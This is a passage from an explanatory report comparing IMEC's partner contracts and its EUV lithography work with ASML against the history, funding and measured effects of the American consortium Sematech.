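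IMEC's researchers could see how all the materials performed, so the partners had to trust IMEC's staff more than they trusted one another. They had to believe that no researcher would hint at the results to a favourite client, and that IMEC would not steer the next programme towards one supplier's material without good reason.

### The 3D programme in numbers

Leten and colleagues give a detailed breakdown of the 3D integration programme, which was five years old when they wrote. Its 34 industrial partners came from most parts of the chip industry. They designed or manufactured chips, sold design software, packaged and tested finished chips, or supplied machines and materials.

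| Measure | 3D integration programme |
|---|---|
| Industrial partners | 34 |
| Turnover from public funding | 2% |
| Turnover from suppliers | 14% |
| Turnover from other partners, such as chipmakers and design firms | 84% |
| Team members on IMEC's payroll | 69% |
| Team members who were residents | 24% |
| Team members who were doctoral students | 7% |
| Patent filings | 13 |
| Scientific papers | 74 |

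Public money paid for 2 percent of the programme, compared with 15 percent of IMEC's total budget in 2011. However, the programme started with background IP from three years of internal experiments, which IMEC's public grants probably helped pay for. The 2 percent does not include that earlier work, so a government copying the model could not expect industry to pay 98 percent from the first day.

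The large share from chip designers and manufacturers fits their access to foreground IP on both design and manufacturing. Other partners had access to smaller parts of it. Leten and colleagues do not say whether the suppliers' 14 percent includes machines and materials suppliers provided free. If it does not, the figure understates the suppliers' contribution.

Thirteen patent filings in five years is not many for 34 firms. The partners were probably paying more for early access to know-how, such as which methods had failed, than for patents. The programme also produced almost six papers for every patent filing, so competitors outside it could read some of the results without paying. IMEC as a whole published 1,773 papers in 2011 and applied for 133 patents. It was Belgium's largest applicant in the European Patent Office's index for 2024, with 203 applications.

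Almost a quarter of the team were residents, compared with about 18 percent of everyone working at IMEC. The second figure is calculated from the slides from about 2012, which list 350 residents, 250 doctoral students and 1,300 employees.

### An invented example

Real fees are confidential, so the figures in this example are invented. Ten firms join a three-year programme that costs IMEC 18 million euros a year to run. Each pays an entrance fee of 600,000 euros and then 1.8 million a year. The yearly fees cover the running costs. The entrance fees, 6 million in total, go towards the research IMEC did beforehand.

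One of the ten, a chipmaker, pays 6 million euros in fees over the three years. It also pays 900,000 in salaries for the two residents it sends to Leuven and 1 million for a private side project, which brings its total to 7.9 million.

The shared programme produces 20 inventions. IMEC's researchers make eight of them alone (R0). Nine come from joint work with partners (R1), and the chipmaker's residents helped with two of those. The last three concern particular suppliers' materials, and the suppliers have restricted them (R1*). The side project adds one more invention (R2).

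| What the chipmaker gets | Number of inventions |
|---|---|
| Sole ownership (R2) | 1 |
| Joint ownership (R1) | 2 |
| A licence (8 R0 and 7 R1) | 15 |
| No access (R1*) | 3 |

Running the whole programme alone would have cost the chipmaker 54 million euros, plus the cost of the earlier research. It has saved most of that, but its rivals in the programme can use nearly everything it can, including the two inventions that its own residents helped to make. Only the side project is exclusive to the chipmaker. Any other lead over its rivals will have to come from how well it combines the shared results with what it already knows.

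IMEC bears the risk that too few firms join. If only five join at the same fees, the yearly income is 9 million euros while the costs are still 18 million, and IMEC must shrink the programme, charge more or use its grant. A firm that joins late adds income without adding much cost.

The example is simpler than a real programme, in which partners do not all pay the same or have the same rights, and suppliers may pay partly in machines. A toolmaker in the example programme might have licences to only three or four of the inventions.

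### Keeping information apart

Each firm's contract determines which meetings its people may attend, since the rules on access would mean little if everyone attended the same ones. IMEC divides a programme into blocks of related work, each with its own team of researchers led by an IMEC employee. Project managers and a scientific director coordinate the blocks. The teams meet every week or two. Twice a year IMEC presents the new intellectual property to the partners' senior managers and discusses with them whether and how to continue.

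Between these meetings, firms keep in touch through account managers, steering committees and "Partner Technical Weeks", which IMEC holds twice a year. Rivals who meet this often could be tempted to discuss prices or production plans, which competition law forbids. IMEC has staff guidelines on this risk and asks partners to follow a code of conduct that includes obeying competition law.

Information is harder to control with residents than in meetings, because a resident sees results as they come off the machine, months before anyone writes them up. Employers send residents to Leuven partly for this early access. A resident is supposed to report back what the employer's contract covers and keep everything else confidential. IMEC's information security policy applies to outsiders who use its systems, and its procedure for security incidents explicitly covers residents. Residents can also report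 misconduct through IMEC's whistleblower channel. IMEC aims to acknowledge a report within 7 days and to finish any full investigation within 90 days after that.

Such rules protect files better than conversations. IMEC can stop a resident from opening another team's data, but in its annual report for 2025 it advertises that competitors "work side by side" in its cleanrooms. An engineer who shares a room with a rival's engineers for two years will learn something about which problems worry them. The partners must have decided that this is acceptable, or perhaps that they learn as much as they reveal.

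In the same annual report, IMEC lists leaks and espionage as serious business risks and acknowledges that it handles highly sensitive research data in an environment that includes competitors. It has tightened control over who can open which data, uses software to stop confidential information from leaving, and has a team that watches for attacks. In 2025 it paid particular attention to university research groups whose computers connect to its network, and it began a project to improve security inside its fabs, which was to continue in 2026. Staff bonuses depend partly on company-wide targets that cover information security, among other subjects.

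One stated purpose of the software is to reduce the number of data leaks. This suggests that leaks of some kind happen, as they do in most large organisations, but it does not mean that one partner's secrets have reached another. IMEC's table of business-conduct figures covers convictions for corruption, fines and lawsuits over late payment, all zero in 2025, but does not include leaks. IMEC also obtained no external assurance for the sustainability statement in which it describes these protections. A cautious partner would want to inspect the arrangements itself, and IMEC says that clients do make security assessments.

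### How good is the evidence?

Most of what is known about the four classes comes from people close to IMEC. Two of the 2013 paper's authors were IMEC employees: Van Helleputte, who devised the affiliation programme, and André Clerix, who managed the institute's patents and litigation. The paper draws on internal documents and interviews with IMEC managers between 2010 and 2013. The interviewers recorded conversations of one to two hours and went back to clear up details, but they did not draw on interviews with partner firms.

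This makes the paper a good source on what the rules were, since few people could know them better than Clerix, but a weaker one on whether they worked. A manager at IMEC may sincerely believe that partners discuss their plans openly when engineers at a partner firm know that it has told its residents never to mention certain subjects.

Other work on the subject has similar limits. IMEC's publications database lists Ryckaert as one of IMEC's own authors. Yaghmaie's doctoral thesis, *Analyzing Innovation Ecosystems*, covers ten Belgian and Dutch cases of research collaboration in nano-electronics and is based on interviews with managers responsible for strategy and partnerships. Vanhaverbeke, who co-wrote the 2013 paper, supervised the thesis, and two of his co-authors examined it. Yaghmaie recommended that later researchers study collaborations that fail and ask why small firms leave them.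 Such research would help in judging IMEC, since satisfied partners are easier to find and more willing to talk.

Odusanya and Chesbrough (2008) were more questioning in *IMEC(A+B)*, a case study for business students. They described IMEC as innovative and successful, but asked whether its open approach to intellectual property could support an investment in 300mm wafer research much larger than any it had made before. They expected the decision to expose both the strengths and the limits of the model. IMEC made the investment and the model supported it, though with a new class of customer. Chipmakers helped pay by becoming core partners, who had better terms than other customers.

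The best evidence that the contracts work is that firms keep signing them. Van den hove told CSIS that most of the major chip companies had worked with IMEC for more than 20 years and kept large teams there. Intel, Samsung and TSMC have their own laboratories and lawyers, and could leave if they were regularly losing secrets. Texas Instruments tried many programmes before committing to core partnership, which suggests that it was satisfied with them.

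However, a firm might put up with some leakage because no other institute has the same machines, so repeat business doesn't prove that everyone is treated well. The total of 587 companies includes every firm that ever joined a programme, so it doesn't show how many left or why. Small suppliers are the partners most likely to have a complaint, but they are also the least able to raise it because their biggest customers examine new materials at IMEC.

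Leten and colleagues expected partners to want less shared research and more restricted or private work. For decades chipmakers had roughly agreed that the next step was to make transistors smaller, so they could plan shared research years ahead. But the industry was also starting to add new functions to chips, such as sensors, for markets that change faster and are harder to predict. The four classes can accommodate some of this shift, but IMEC keeps no rights to R2. If partners moved most of their money into private projects, IMEC would have little new background IP with which to start the next shared programme.

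## IMEC, ASML and the development of EUV lithography

IMEC's closest partner among toolmakers is ASML, the Dutch company whose lithography machines print circuits onto wafers. Both organisations started in 1984. Van den hove helped set up the partnership soon after finishing his doctorate, and he told an IMEC interviewer in 2026 that it was still one of the main supports of IMEC's technical lead. For much of the partnership, they worked on extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which uses light of a far shorter wavelength than earlier machines did. *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography* (VerWey, 2024) dates the first products containing EUV-made chips to 2019 and describes ASML as the sole supplier of the machines.

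### How light prints a circuit

A factory coats the wafer with photoresist, a material that changes chemically where light strikes it. The lithography machine then uses a patterned plate, called a mask, to project a shrunken image of the circuit onto the coating. A liquid washes away either the exposed or the unexposed parts, and etching cuts the remaining pattern into the layer below. An advanced chip needs dozens of such layers, and each must line up with the previous one.

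Light spreads as it passes fine detail, which blurs the image, and shorter wavelengths spread less. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *EUV Lithography Science* gives the approximate limit for evenly spaced lines:

smallest line width ≈ 0.25 × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

Numerical aperture, or NA, measures how wide a cone of light the machine focuses onto the wafer. The formula gives these limits for one older type of machine and three EUV machines:

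| Machine | Wavelength | NA | Smallest line width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ultraviolet, with water between lens and wafer | 193 nm | 1.35 | 36 nm |
| ASML's first EUV research machine (2006) | 13.5 nm | 0.25 | 13.5 nm |
| Standard EUV production machine | 13.5 nm | 0.33 | 10 nm |
| High-NA EUV machine | 13.5 nm | 0.55 | 6 nm |

Factories do not quite reach these limits with a single exposure, but they can get past them by exposing the same layer several times. By 2010 the older machines could make 22-nanometre features this way, according to Works in Progress' *How ASML took over the world*. However, each extra exposure takes time and has to line up with the one before.

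EUV light was hard to use because air and glass absorb it. An EUV machine therefore has to work in a vacuum, with mirrors instead of lenses. It makes the light by firing a laser at drops of molten tin. Even the best mirrors reflect only about 70 percent of EUV light, so less than 3 percent remains after ten reflections. With so little light, each wafer takes longer to expose, and a slow machine may never earn back its price.

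The weak light also made the photoresist harder to design. A particle of EUV light carries about 14 times as much energy as one from a 193-nanometre machine, so the same dose of energy contains far fewer particles. They land at random, which leaves the edges of the lines ragged. A less sensitive resist makes the edges smoother by absorbing more particles, but it also needs more light. Engineers therefore had to develop the machine and the resist together. Van den hove told CSIS that ASML "focuses on the machine" while IMEC develops the process.

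### Early tests and the Alpha Demo Tool

Resist makers needed EUV light before ASML could offer them a machine. According to Shivakumar, IMEC ran tests with six resist makers at the Paul Scherrer Institute in Switzerland. The institute has a synchrotron, a particle accelerator that produces intense EUV light. Goethal, Jockheere and colleagues (2007) describe how IMEC tracked resists' progress with interference lithography, in which overlapping beams print regular stripes. The method shows whether a resist can hold a fine line, but not how well it will print a whole circuit.

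In August 2006 ASML shipped its first two EUV research machines, called Alpha Demo Tools. They could expose an area as large as a complete chip. One went to IMEC and the other to a college of the State University of New York at Albany. DSPE (2006), a Dutch society for precision engineering, reported that the two centres squabbled over which had received the first.

IMEC's lithography programme had more than 30 partners at the time. *IMEC installing world's first 'extreme' UV process tool* (2006) names nine chipmakers among them, including Intel, Samsung, Micron and TSMC. IMEC planned to study how to handle and clean masks inside a factory, which flaws in a mask would show up on the wafer, and whether the machine's optics stayed stable. It also continued the work on resists and ragged lines. These problems would affect every buyer, so the partners had little reason to keep the answers from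 one another.

TSMC became a core partner in 2005. The next year it sent a researcher to Leuven to work with the Alpha Demo Tool and prepare EUV for volume production. According to Shivakumar, TSMC concluded after this work that EUV could succeed, and ordered a development machine for delivery in 2013. Its first EUV process, N7+, entered volume production in the second quarter of 2019, according to Design & Reuse's *TSMC's N7+ Technology is First EUV Process Delivering Customer Products to Market*. AnandTech's *TSMC Outlines Path to EUV Success* says Samsung was the first user, but that TSMC owned 42 percent of the world's installed EUV machines in 2019.

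This was about a decade later than the partners had hoped. ASML (2006) thought it could ship pre-production machines as early as 2009. The light source caused much of the delay. In October 2006 an ASML executive said that both research machines had low-power sources and that the next machines would still be too slow for manufacturing (Montgomery, 2006, *ASML takes first EUV preproduction tool order*). IMEC could help by finding resists that needed less light, but ASML and its suppliers had to make the source brighter.

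### What each side gained

IMEC let ASML learn about many customers' problems at one site. A chipmaker testing a machine in its own factory might tell ASML that the lines were ragged without revealing the resist or etching recipe it had used. At IMEC, ASML's engineers could work on such a fault with people who knew the whole process. IMEC also made some high-quality sensor chips for ASML's EUV machines.

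Chipmakers could try a machine before buying it and learn what else they would have to change in their factories. Resist makers gained even more relative to their size, since few could justify buying a lithography machine only to test their own products. IMEC gained equipment that attracted clients to its other programmes.

TSMC used IMEC for more than lithography. In 2010 it did not want to develop a manufacturing process for certain specialised chips until it was sure of enough orders, but customers would not order until the process existed. IMEC agreed to show that the technologies worked and then pass them to TSMC for production.

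### The High-NA laboratory

ASML's next generation of machines raised the numerical aperture from 0.33 to 0.55, which allowed finer lines but created new problems. Depth of focus, the range over which an image stays sharp, shrinks with the square of the numerical aperture, so it fell to about a third of its previous value. The resist must therefore be thinner, which means it gives less protection during etching. The new mirrors also shrink the pattern more in one direction than the other, so with masks of the usual size, each exposure covers only half the previous area. A large chip may need two exposures joined together.

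ASML and IMEC began preparing for these changes in 2018. ASML and the German company Zeiss, which makes the mirrors, worked on the machine. IMEC worked with suppliers on resists, masks, etching and ways to find defects. Ronse (2022), who led lithography research at IMEC, expected a joint laboratory to open in 2023. It opened in June 2024 in Veldhoven, the Dutch town where ASML has its headquarters.

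IMEC's *Preparing High NA EUV for high-volume manufacturing* describes three groups of users of a High NA EUV machine. Chipmakers can develop private uses for it before they have a machine of their own. Suppliers can test materials and equipment on it. IMEC and partners in its patterning programme use it for research on later generations, and some of the preparation and follow-up work takes place in Leuven. According to ASML (2024), the laboratory printed lines 10 nanometres wide, a first for a machine of this kind.

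The location makes the laboratory less neutral than IMEC's own cleanroom. A chipmaker that runs private tests there has to trust ASML as well as IMEC. Chipmakers may accept this easily, because all the leading ones already rely on ASML's engineers to keep their factories running. A firm that sells measuring machines in competition with ASML might be more reluctant.

In March 2025 ASML and IMEC signed a five-year agreement to bring ASML's whole range of products into IMEC's pilot line, including both types of EUV machine, older lithography machines and equipment for measuring wafers. According to ASML (2025), the money comes from its own investment, European and Flemish funds for NanoIC, and the Dutch government. A year later a newer High-NA machine arrived in Leuven. Van den hove said it would give partners "the earliest and most comprehensive access" to the technology (*imec installs advanced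 high NA EUV system*, 2026).

Intel got its earliest access to High-NA lithography in its own factory rather than through IMEC. It installed the first commercial High-NA machine there in 2024, according to Evertiq's *Intel Foundry and ASML report High NA EUV production milestone* (2026). Chen (2026), in *Intel qualifies High-NA EUV for Panther Lake*, reported that ASML confirmed in July 2026 that Intel was the first company to ship a high-volume processor made partly with High-NA machines. By September Intel had run a million wafers through them, about three quarters of the world total, according to Amir (2026) in *Intel says it has already passed a million High-NA EUV wafers*. Intel's figure includes routine testing and production, so it does not measure how much each site learned, but it does show that a rich firm can work directly with the toolmaker and get ahead of its rivals. The shared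 laboratory matters more to firms that are still deciding whether to buy. Only four customers had working High-NA machines in September, according to Huang (2026) in *High NA EUV chips near production, but economics will be the pacemaker*.

### Was IMEC crucial?

Shivakumar calls IMEC's role in EUV "crucial" but notes that Intel, IBM, TSMC and Zeiss also made major contributions. He was writing to persuade the United States to work more closely with IMEC, and the history of EUV supports a narrower claim than his.

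The idea of EUV lithography came from outside IMEC. Hiroo Kinoshita projected the first EUV images in Japan and reported them to a sceptical audience in 1986, according to SPIE's *Hiroo Kinoshita*. *Making EUV* (Hofman, 2022) recounts how laboratories in the United States and the Netherlands soon took up the work. In 1997 Intel and other American chipmakers formed a company, EUV LLC, to pay for research at three national laboratories: Lawrence Livermore, Sandia and Lawrence Berkeley. The programme cost about $250 million and had a working prototype by 2001. ASML got the American government's permission to join in 1999, but its Japanese rival Nikon did not join.

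ASML's own development work was also much larger than anything IMEC did on the machine. At its peak, about 250 people worked on it at ASML, Zeiss, Philips, the Dutch research organisation TNO and other suppliers, according to DSPE. Zeiss's mirrors were essential. In 2013 ASML bought Cymer, an American maker of light sources, to speed up development of the EUV light source, which was holding the technology back.

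In 2012 ASML asked its largest customers for money, and Intel, TSMC and Samsung agreed to buy 23 percent of the company for about 3.85 billion euros. They also promised 1.38 billion euros over five years for research on EUV and on machines for 450mm wafers. The research money came to about 276 million euros a year, almost as much as IMEC's entire revenue in 2011. ASML promised to make the results available to all chipmakers. The three rivals thus paid for shared research through their common supplier rather than through a neutral institute or a consortium of their own.

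Work on the process also took place outside IMEC. Lawrence Berkeley has used a series of experimental EUV machines to study imaging and resists since 2001, five years before IMEC received its Alpha Demo Tool. Albany received one in the same month as IMEC, and it already had EUV masks and many chipmakers and suppliers on site. Shivakumar's claim that Albany's engineers helped create the tool seems doubtful, because ASML described Albany as a customer and DSPE did not name it among the development partners.

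IMEC can reasonably take credit for bringing chipmakers, resist makers and mask makers together around a working machine, and for keeping them working together through more than ten years of delay. TSMC's decision to order a machine after its work in Leuven is the clearest evidence that this mattered. But TSMC also had its own research and later a stake in ASML, so IMEC's share of the result cannot be measured. Without IMEC, ASML would probably have sent more of the work to Albany or to chipmakers' own factories. EUV might have arrived later, but it probably would not have failed.

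However, ASML sent both of its first EUV machines to shared research centres rather than to a single chipmaker. This is good evidence that it saw value in a common test site, whether or not that site had to be IMEC.

Access to shared research did not determine which chipmaker benefited most. Intel helped found the American programme, became a core partner of IMEC in 2003 and bought the largest stake in ASML in 2012. But it only began using EUV in volume production in 2023, four years after TSMC.

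### A dominant supplier at a neutral institute

Belgium has no large chipmaker that could dominate IMEC, but ASML has had unusual influence on its research. Mircea Dusa worked at IMEC for ten years as a resident from ASML. IMEC credits him with bringing its lithography research strategy closer to ASML's plans for future machines. He also created the Advanced Patterning Center, which became a test floor for new products from ASML and many other suppliers. He joined IMEC's staff in 2019.

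ASML has no commercial competitor in EUV, so any favouritism by IMEC would matter more in measurement and inspection, where ASML, KLA, Applied Materials and Hitachi High-Tech all sell machines that check wafers for errors. The 2025 agreement puts ASML's measurement and inspection machines into the pilot line alongside its lithography equipment. Engineers who develop a process with one company's machines may find it easier to keep using them, even if nobody intends to favour that company. IMEC's restrictions on suppliers' results do not determine whose machines it uses every day.

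Other toolmakers have continued to work with IMEC. In its review of 2025, IMEC reported that it had extended its partnership with the Japanese toolmaker Tokyo Electron, and it named KLA among the first partners in a new programme on gallium nitride, a material for power electronics. Steven Scheer, who led IMEC's patterning research while it prepared for High-NA, had spent 13 years at Tokyo Electron. These ties suggest that ASML has not driven other suppliers away. They are weak evidence that those suppliers feel they are treated equally, because toolmakers have few other ways to reach the chipmakers that work with IMEC.

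Nikon and Canon have more obvious grounds for complaint, since both make lithography machines but neither sells an EUV one. Shivakumar does not report their views. A research programme built around ASML's machines could neglect other ways of printing circuits, such as Canon's method of stamping the pattern into the resist. IMEC does study some alternatives. It is working with materials suppliers on coatings that arrange themselves into fine patterns, though mainly to improve EUV printing.

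IMEC and ASML are now studying whether to go further, to a numerical aperture of 0.75 to 0.85. The depth of focus would again fall by roughly half. Scheer has said publicly that this depth may be too small to work with, and that the decision will depend on cost and demand. ASML, which would sell such a machine, is helping to pay for IMEC's pilot line until 2030, but the chipmakers that would have to buy the machine are also paying for the research.

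## Sematech, a consortium run by its members

By 1988, 14 American chipmakers belonged to Sematech, a consortium in Austin, Texas. Unlike IMEC's partners, they governed the consortium themselves and staffed it largely with their own engineers. Some members later paid for research at IMEC too, as core partners.

### Why rivals joined

The members came together because they were losing to Japan. Gordon Moore, a founder of Intel, explained why in the National Research Council's *The U.S. Experience*. Japanese factories got 98 percent of their wafers to the end of the production line, compared with 80 to 90 percent in American factories. They also processed two to three times as many wafers in a given time with the same machines. American firms were moving to new generations of chips as fast as they could, but they were poor at manufacturing them.

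Charles Sporck of National Semiconductor urged the industry to act together, and its trade association asked Washington for help, an unusual request from companies that had mostly wanted the government only as a customer. In 1987 a panel advising the Defense Department warned that the decline of American chipmakers might threaten national security. According to Congress's auditors at the GAO, the firms formed Sematech that August, and a law in December authorised federal grants, expected to be $100 million a year for five years. The members had to match the money. Under the terms described in GAO's *Federal Research*, federal, state and local governments together could pay no more than half of Sematech's research costs, and an independent auditor had to report each year on how Sematech used the federal share.

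The grant probably helped persuade companies to join, as well as cutting the members' bills. Clark McFadden, a lawyer who led the discussion in which Moore spoke, doubted that Sematech would have formed without it, because the government's commitment made most companies feel that they could not risk being left out.

Federal money also came with a national purpose, so only American-owned firms could join. Irwin and Klenow (1996), in *High-tech R&D subsidies*, report that Sematech turned down Hitachi's American subsidiary in 1988. Kenneth Flamm and Qifei Wang, in their study for the National Academies, say the same of NEC, which had a factory in the United States. Either both Japanese firms applied or one of the accounts names the wrong firm.

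### Dues, staff and decisions

Each member paid 1 percent of its yearly chip sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million. A firm with sales of $50 million would have paid 2 percent, and one with sales of $3 billion only half a percent. Executives at many smaller firms, including Cypress Semiconductor, said they could not afford the dues or spare their best engineers for a year or more. These firms might also have had little influence as members, since the larger members reputedly had more say over the research.

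About 220 of Sematech's 400 technical staff, or 55 percent, were on loan from member firms for between 6 and 30 months. By comparison, residents made up 24 percent of those in IMEC's programme on stacking chips. Several members' executives told the GAO that Sematech's technology spread most easily from person to person, and an engineer who goes home after two years takes much of it back. David Mowery, an economist who has studied Sematech, credited it with getting firms to send good people. But Sematech lost much of what its staff had learned when they left Austin. IMEC employs most of its researchers itself, so it can carry their knowledge into the next programme.

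Sematech's by-laws forbade it to sell chips. Its members could still do any research they liked on their own, but they could not choose which of Sematech's projects to pay for. They had to agree on one programme worth the money to all of them, and at first they failed to.

### Why Sematech turned to the toolmakers

Sematech originally planned to develop better manufacturing methods on its own production line. The Advisory Council on Federal Participation in SEMATECH (1989) set out the first steps. In 1989 Sematech would show that it could make two kinds of memory chip at factory scale, with features 0.8 microns wide. In 1990 it would begin work at 0.5 microns. IBM was to provide the technology for one of the chips and AT&T for the other.

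According to Moore, the plan worked badly. Some members expected to receive the next generation of technology, while others expected joint research on how to run a factory. Sematech had no full-time leader at the start. It spent heavily on production lines and then found that it could do little to improve manufacturing without running them at full volume. That would have been expensive because Sematech could not sell the chips.

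An even bigger obstacle was that members would not tell one another how they made their chips. Ham and colleagues give this as the main reason Sematech changed direction in its second year. The firms sold competing products, and the details of a manufacturing process could decide whose chips were cheaper or more reliable. But they could all gain from better machines. A chipmaker could help a toolmaker fix an unreliable machine without revealing to its rivals everything it would do with it in its own factory.

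American toolmakers also needed the help. Many were small companies that depended on a single product. Sematech worked with them to make their machines more reliable, taught them quality control and developed a way to calculate the full cost of owning a machine. Mowery compared this work to the advisory services that governments provide for farmers.

Sematech quickly shifted its spending from equipment for its own production lines to projects with toolmakers. Those projects received less than $30 million in 1989 but about $130 million in 1991, out of a total budget of $233 million. Purchases of equipment for its own lines fell from $119 million in 1989 to $45 million in 1990.

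The toolmakers then worried that if they brought their machines to Austin, competitors might learn how the machines worked. Sematech responded by moving most of these projects to the suppliers' own sites and generally letting suppliers keep the intellectual property. The toolmakers had also formed their own organisation to work with Sematech, and it had a seat on the board.

Members still wanted something in return for their dues that other chipmakers could not get free. At first, a toolmaker that developed a machine with Sematech's help could not sell it to non-members for a year. Toolmakers hated this rule because it lost them customers, and non-members objected too. Sematech suspended it in late 1991, but members kept the right to buy first, which put them six to nine months ahead. Sematech also gave up a rule that reserved its know-how for members for two years. These changes made the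 public subsidy easier to defend, since more American firms could benefit, but gave firms less reason to join.

Some members disliked the new mission. LSI Logic and Micron announced in January 1992 that they were leaving, and Harris followed a year later. All three complained that Sematech had stopped developing manufacturing processes and was giving cash to equipment companies instead. They could not keep only the projects they valued.

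Grindley, Mowery and Silverman (1994), in *SEMATECH and collaborative research*, likewise concluded that the original aims were hard to achieve and that Sematech had turned to generic technology and the equipment industry. Mowery later argued that much of Sematech's success came from this ability to adapt, which he attributed to partial public funding combined with industry control of the research agenda. A government agency that held Sematech to its 1987 goals might have kept it working on a plan its members had already found useless. This is a good reason to let members govern, though the three departures show that members who lose a dispute over the agenda may leave.

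### The effect on members' research spending

Irwin and Klenow made the best-known attempt to measure Sematech's effects. They asked whether membership raised or lowered firms' research spending. It might raise spending if firms used Sematech to fund work that each would otherwise have left to the others, or lower it if Sematech did once what several members had been doing separately.

Their model shows how large the second effect could be. Suppose 14 equal firms each pay 1 percent of their sales and the government matches it. Sematech can then do research worth 28 percent of one firm's sales. If each dollar of that research replaces θ dollars of a firm's own, then:

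fall in the firm's total research spending, as a percentage of sales = 28θ − 1

The 1 is the firm's dues, as a percentage of sales. If θ is only 0.1, the firm can cut its own research by 2.8 percent of sales and save 1.8 percent after paying its dues. Because so many firms use the shared research, it can save each firm money even if it is much less useful to that firm than the firm's own research.

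Irwin and Klenow tested this by comparing research spending as a share of sales at 71 American companies from 1970 to 1993.

| | Before 1988 | From 1988 |
|---|---|---|
| Sematech members | 10.5% | 11.4% |
| Non-members | 7.4% | 11.3% |

Non-members' spending rose much faster, but many of them were new firms, which may do more research. Irwin and Klenow therefore compared each firm with its own past, allowing for its age and for industry-wide changes in each year. They found that membership lowered research spending by 1.0 to 1.8 percent of sales. At 1.4 percent, the members in the sample saved about $300 million a year, more than Sematech's whole budget. Savings that large make sense only if Sematech replaced work that several firms had been duplicating.

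However, members differed from non-members from the start, and the method can only partly correct for this. Comparing a firm with its own past removes constant differences, such as consistently higher research spending, but not differences in how spending would have changed after 1988 without Sematech. The members in the sample were established manufacturers, whose spending might have grown more slowly than that of young firms anyway. Irwin and Klenow tried to address this by using firm size to predict membership, but size was a poor predictor. Their sample also contained only 6 of the 14 members because it covered only companies whose main business was chips, which excluded IBM and Hewlett-Packard, for example.

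Flamm and Wang re-examined the data and found further problems. Twelve of the 71 companies were not directly involved in making or designing chips. Irwin and Klenow had also swapped the results for two measures of research spending, and one estimate that they printed as a fall of 1.04 percentage points should have been about 0.01. Another estimate, a fall of 1.53 points, held up. Flamm and Wang then added 46 companies and five more years of data, but the results became less precise. They concluded that Sematech seemed to have reduced its members' research spending somewhat, but found no clear effect on the spending of the toolmakers that worked with it.

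Even a reliable figure would not settle whether Sematech was worth the public money. Irwin and Klenow argued that firms need no subsidy to stop duplicating one another's work, since doing so saves them money. Flamm and Wang replied that sharing can also lead to research that would not otherwise happen. If two firms split the cost of the groundwork, each may find that a private project it had rejected is now worth doing. Total spending could rise or fall, and neither result would show whether the research was good.

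### Did members get their money's worth?

Link, Teece and Finan (1996), in *Estimating the Benefits from Collaboration*, measured the benefits more directly by calculating the rate of return that member companies earned on a sample of Sematech projects completed by April 1993. This avoids comparing members with different kinds of firms. But a return on selected projects may not apply to the whole budget, which also paid for the failed early plan. The calculation also excluded benefits to non-members and the public, so it cannot show whether the government should have paid half.

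Intel believed that Sematech had saved it $200 million to $300 million through better yields and more efficient production, in return for about $17 million a year. The $17 million is more than the maximum dues, so it probably includes the cost of the engineers Intel sent. In a GAO survey, executives from most member firms said they were generally satisfied. They especially valued better ways to evaluate machines, design factories and control defects. A Sematech strategist told a conference that members earned 540 percent a year on their investment, according to Silicon Semiconductor's *SEMATECH’s collaborative model*, but he was also promoting the consortium's way of working to other industries.

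The members' spending after the subsidy ended is more convincing evidence of Sematech's value. Sematech's budget averaged $200 million a year while the government paid half of it. Federal funding stopped in 1996, but the 1997 budget was still about $160 million. Even excluding the $24 million a year for the 300mm project, which included foreign firms, the members were paying more than the roughly $100 million they had paid before. Flamm and Wang considered this the one certain fact about Sematech's value, but it applies only to firms that stayed. Moore was disappointed that essentially no new American companies had joined, even though the number of American companies in the industry was growing rapidly.

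American chipmakers recovered much of their lost market share in the 1990s, and Sematech often gets some of the credit. In 1992 GAO concluded that a consortium of this kind could help an industry improve its technological position, but was unsure whether the result could be repeated elsewhere. Around the same time, the dollar fell, the United States signed a chip trade agreement with Japan, the market shifted from memory chips towards microprocessors, and the Japanese economy then went into a long slump. Nobody has separated Sematech's contribution from the effects of these other changes.

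### Sematech compared with IMEC

The table sets Sematech in its first decade beside IMEC.

| | Sematech | IMEC |
|---|---|---|
| Who governs? | Member firms, with one board seat for the toolmakers' organisation | Its own board and executives |
| Who pays? | Members, according to their sales, and the federal government | Client firms, through contracts, and public bodies |
| Who owns the scarce equipment or knowledge? | Sematech owned its production line and some patents; toolmakers generally owned the results of their projects | IMEC owns most of it and shares some patents with partners |
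| Who may use the results? | Members first, then other firms | Each partner, as far as its contract allows |
| Who may publish them? | Sematech, which kept some technical data unpublished | IMEC, within the limits of its contracts |
| Who may join? | American-owned firms | Firms from most countries |
| What must a firm join? | Everything | One programme or more |
| How does it leave? | With two years' notice | By not renewing its contract |

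Sematech raised money much faster than IMEC. Within about a year it had a budget of roughly $200 million, whereas IMEC started with a few million euros and grew over decades. Rich companies that agree they are in trouble can pool a lot of money, especially if a government matches it. Sematech's members took longer to agree on how to spend the money. IMEC avoids much of this delay by choosing the research subject itself, though it may first spend years on its own experiments.

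Control by its members also kept Sematech's work close to their own problems. Its staff came from the members' factories and knew which machines kept breaking down. When the first plan failed, the firms paying for it could replace it within a couple of years, whereas IMEC's clients can only stop paying.

Sematech also gave competitors a place to talk. American firms had been wary of discussing their plans because of competition law, which Congress had relaxed for joint research in 1984. According to Moore, once the firms could talk about Sematech's work, they found that they were trying to solve much the same problems, and they wasted less effort on ideas that had already failed for others. IMEC's partners learn some of the same kind of information through IMEC, but IMEC decides what to ask them and what to pass on.

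IMEC's arrangement works better when firms disagree. When Sematech turned from manufacturing processes to toolmakers, a firm that cared only about processes had to accept the change or leave. At IMEC it could have stayed in one programme and skipped another. Separate contracts also let IMEC include small firms, foreign firms and suppliers without asking its existing clients to agree on the terms.

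Sematech had trouble becoming international. In the mid-1990s, when IMEC had already been selling to foreign firms for years, Sematech wanted foreign members' dues and set up subsidiaries for them to join. Former supporters in Washington worried that foreigners would get knowledge that American taxpayers had paid for. Sematech therefore required the new members to get written permission before using unpublished data from the years of federal funding, and it did not guarantee them licences to its patents. Korean, Taiwanese and European companies joined on these terms, but no Japanese companies did.

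Several companies belonged to both organisations. Of IMEC's five original core partners in 2003, Intel had helped found Sematech. The other four had joined Sematech's 300mm subsidiary, if Infineon is counted through Siemens, whose chip business it took over. Samsung had left the subsidiary at the end of 1997. Texas Instruments and TSMC also became core partners of IMEC. Texas Instruments had helped found Sematech, and TSMC had joined the subsidiary.

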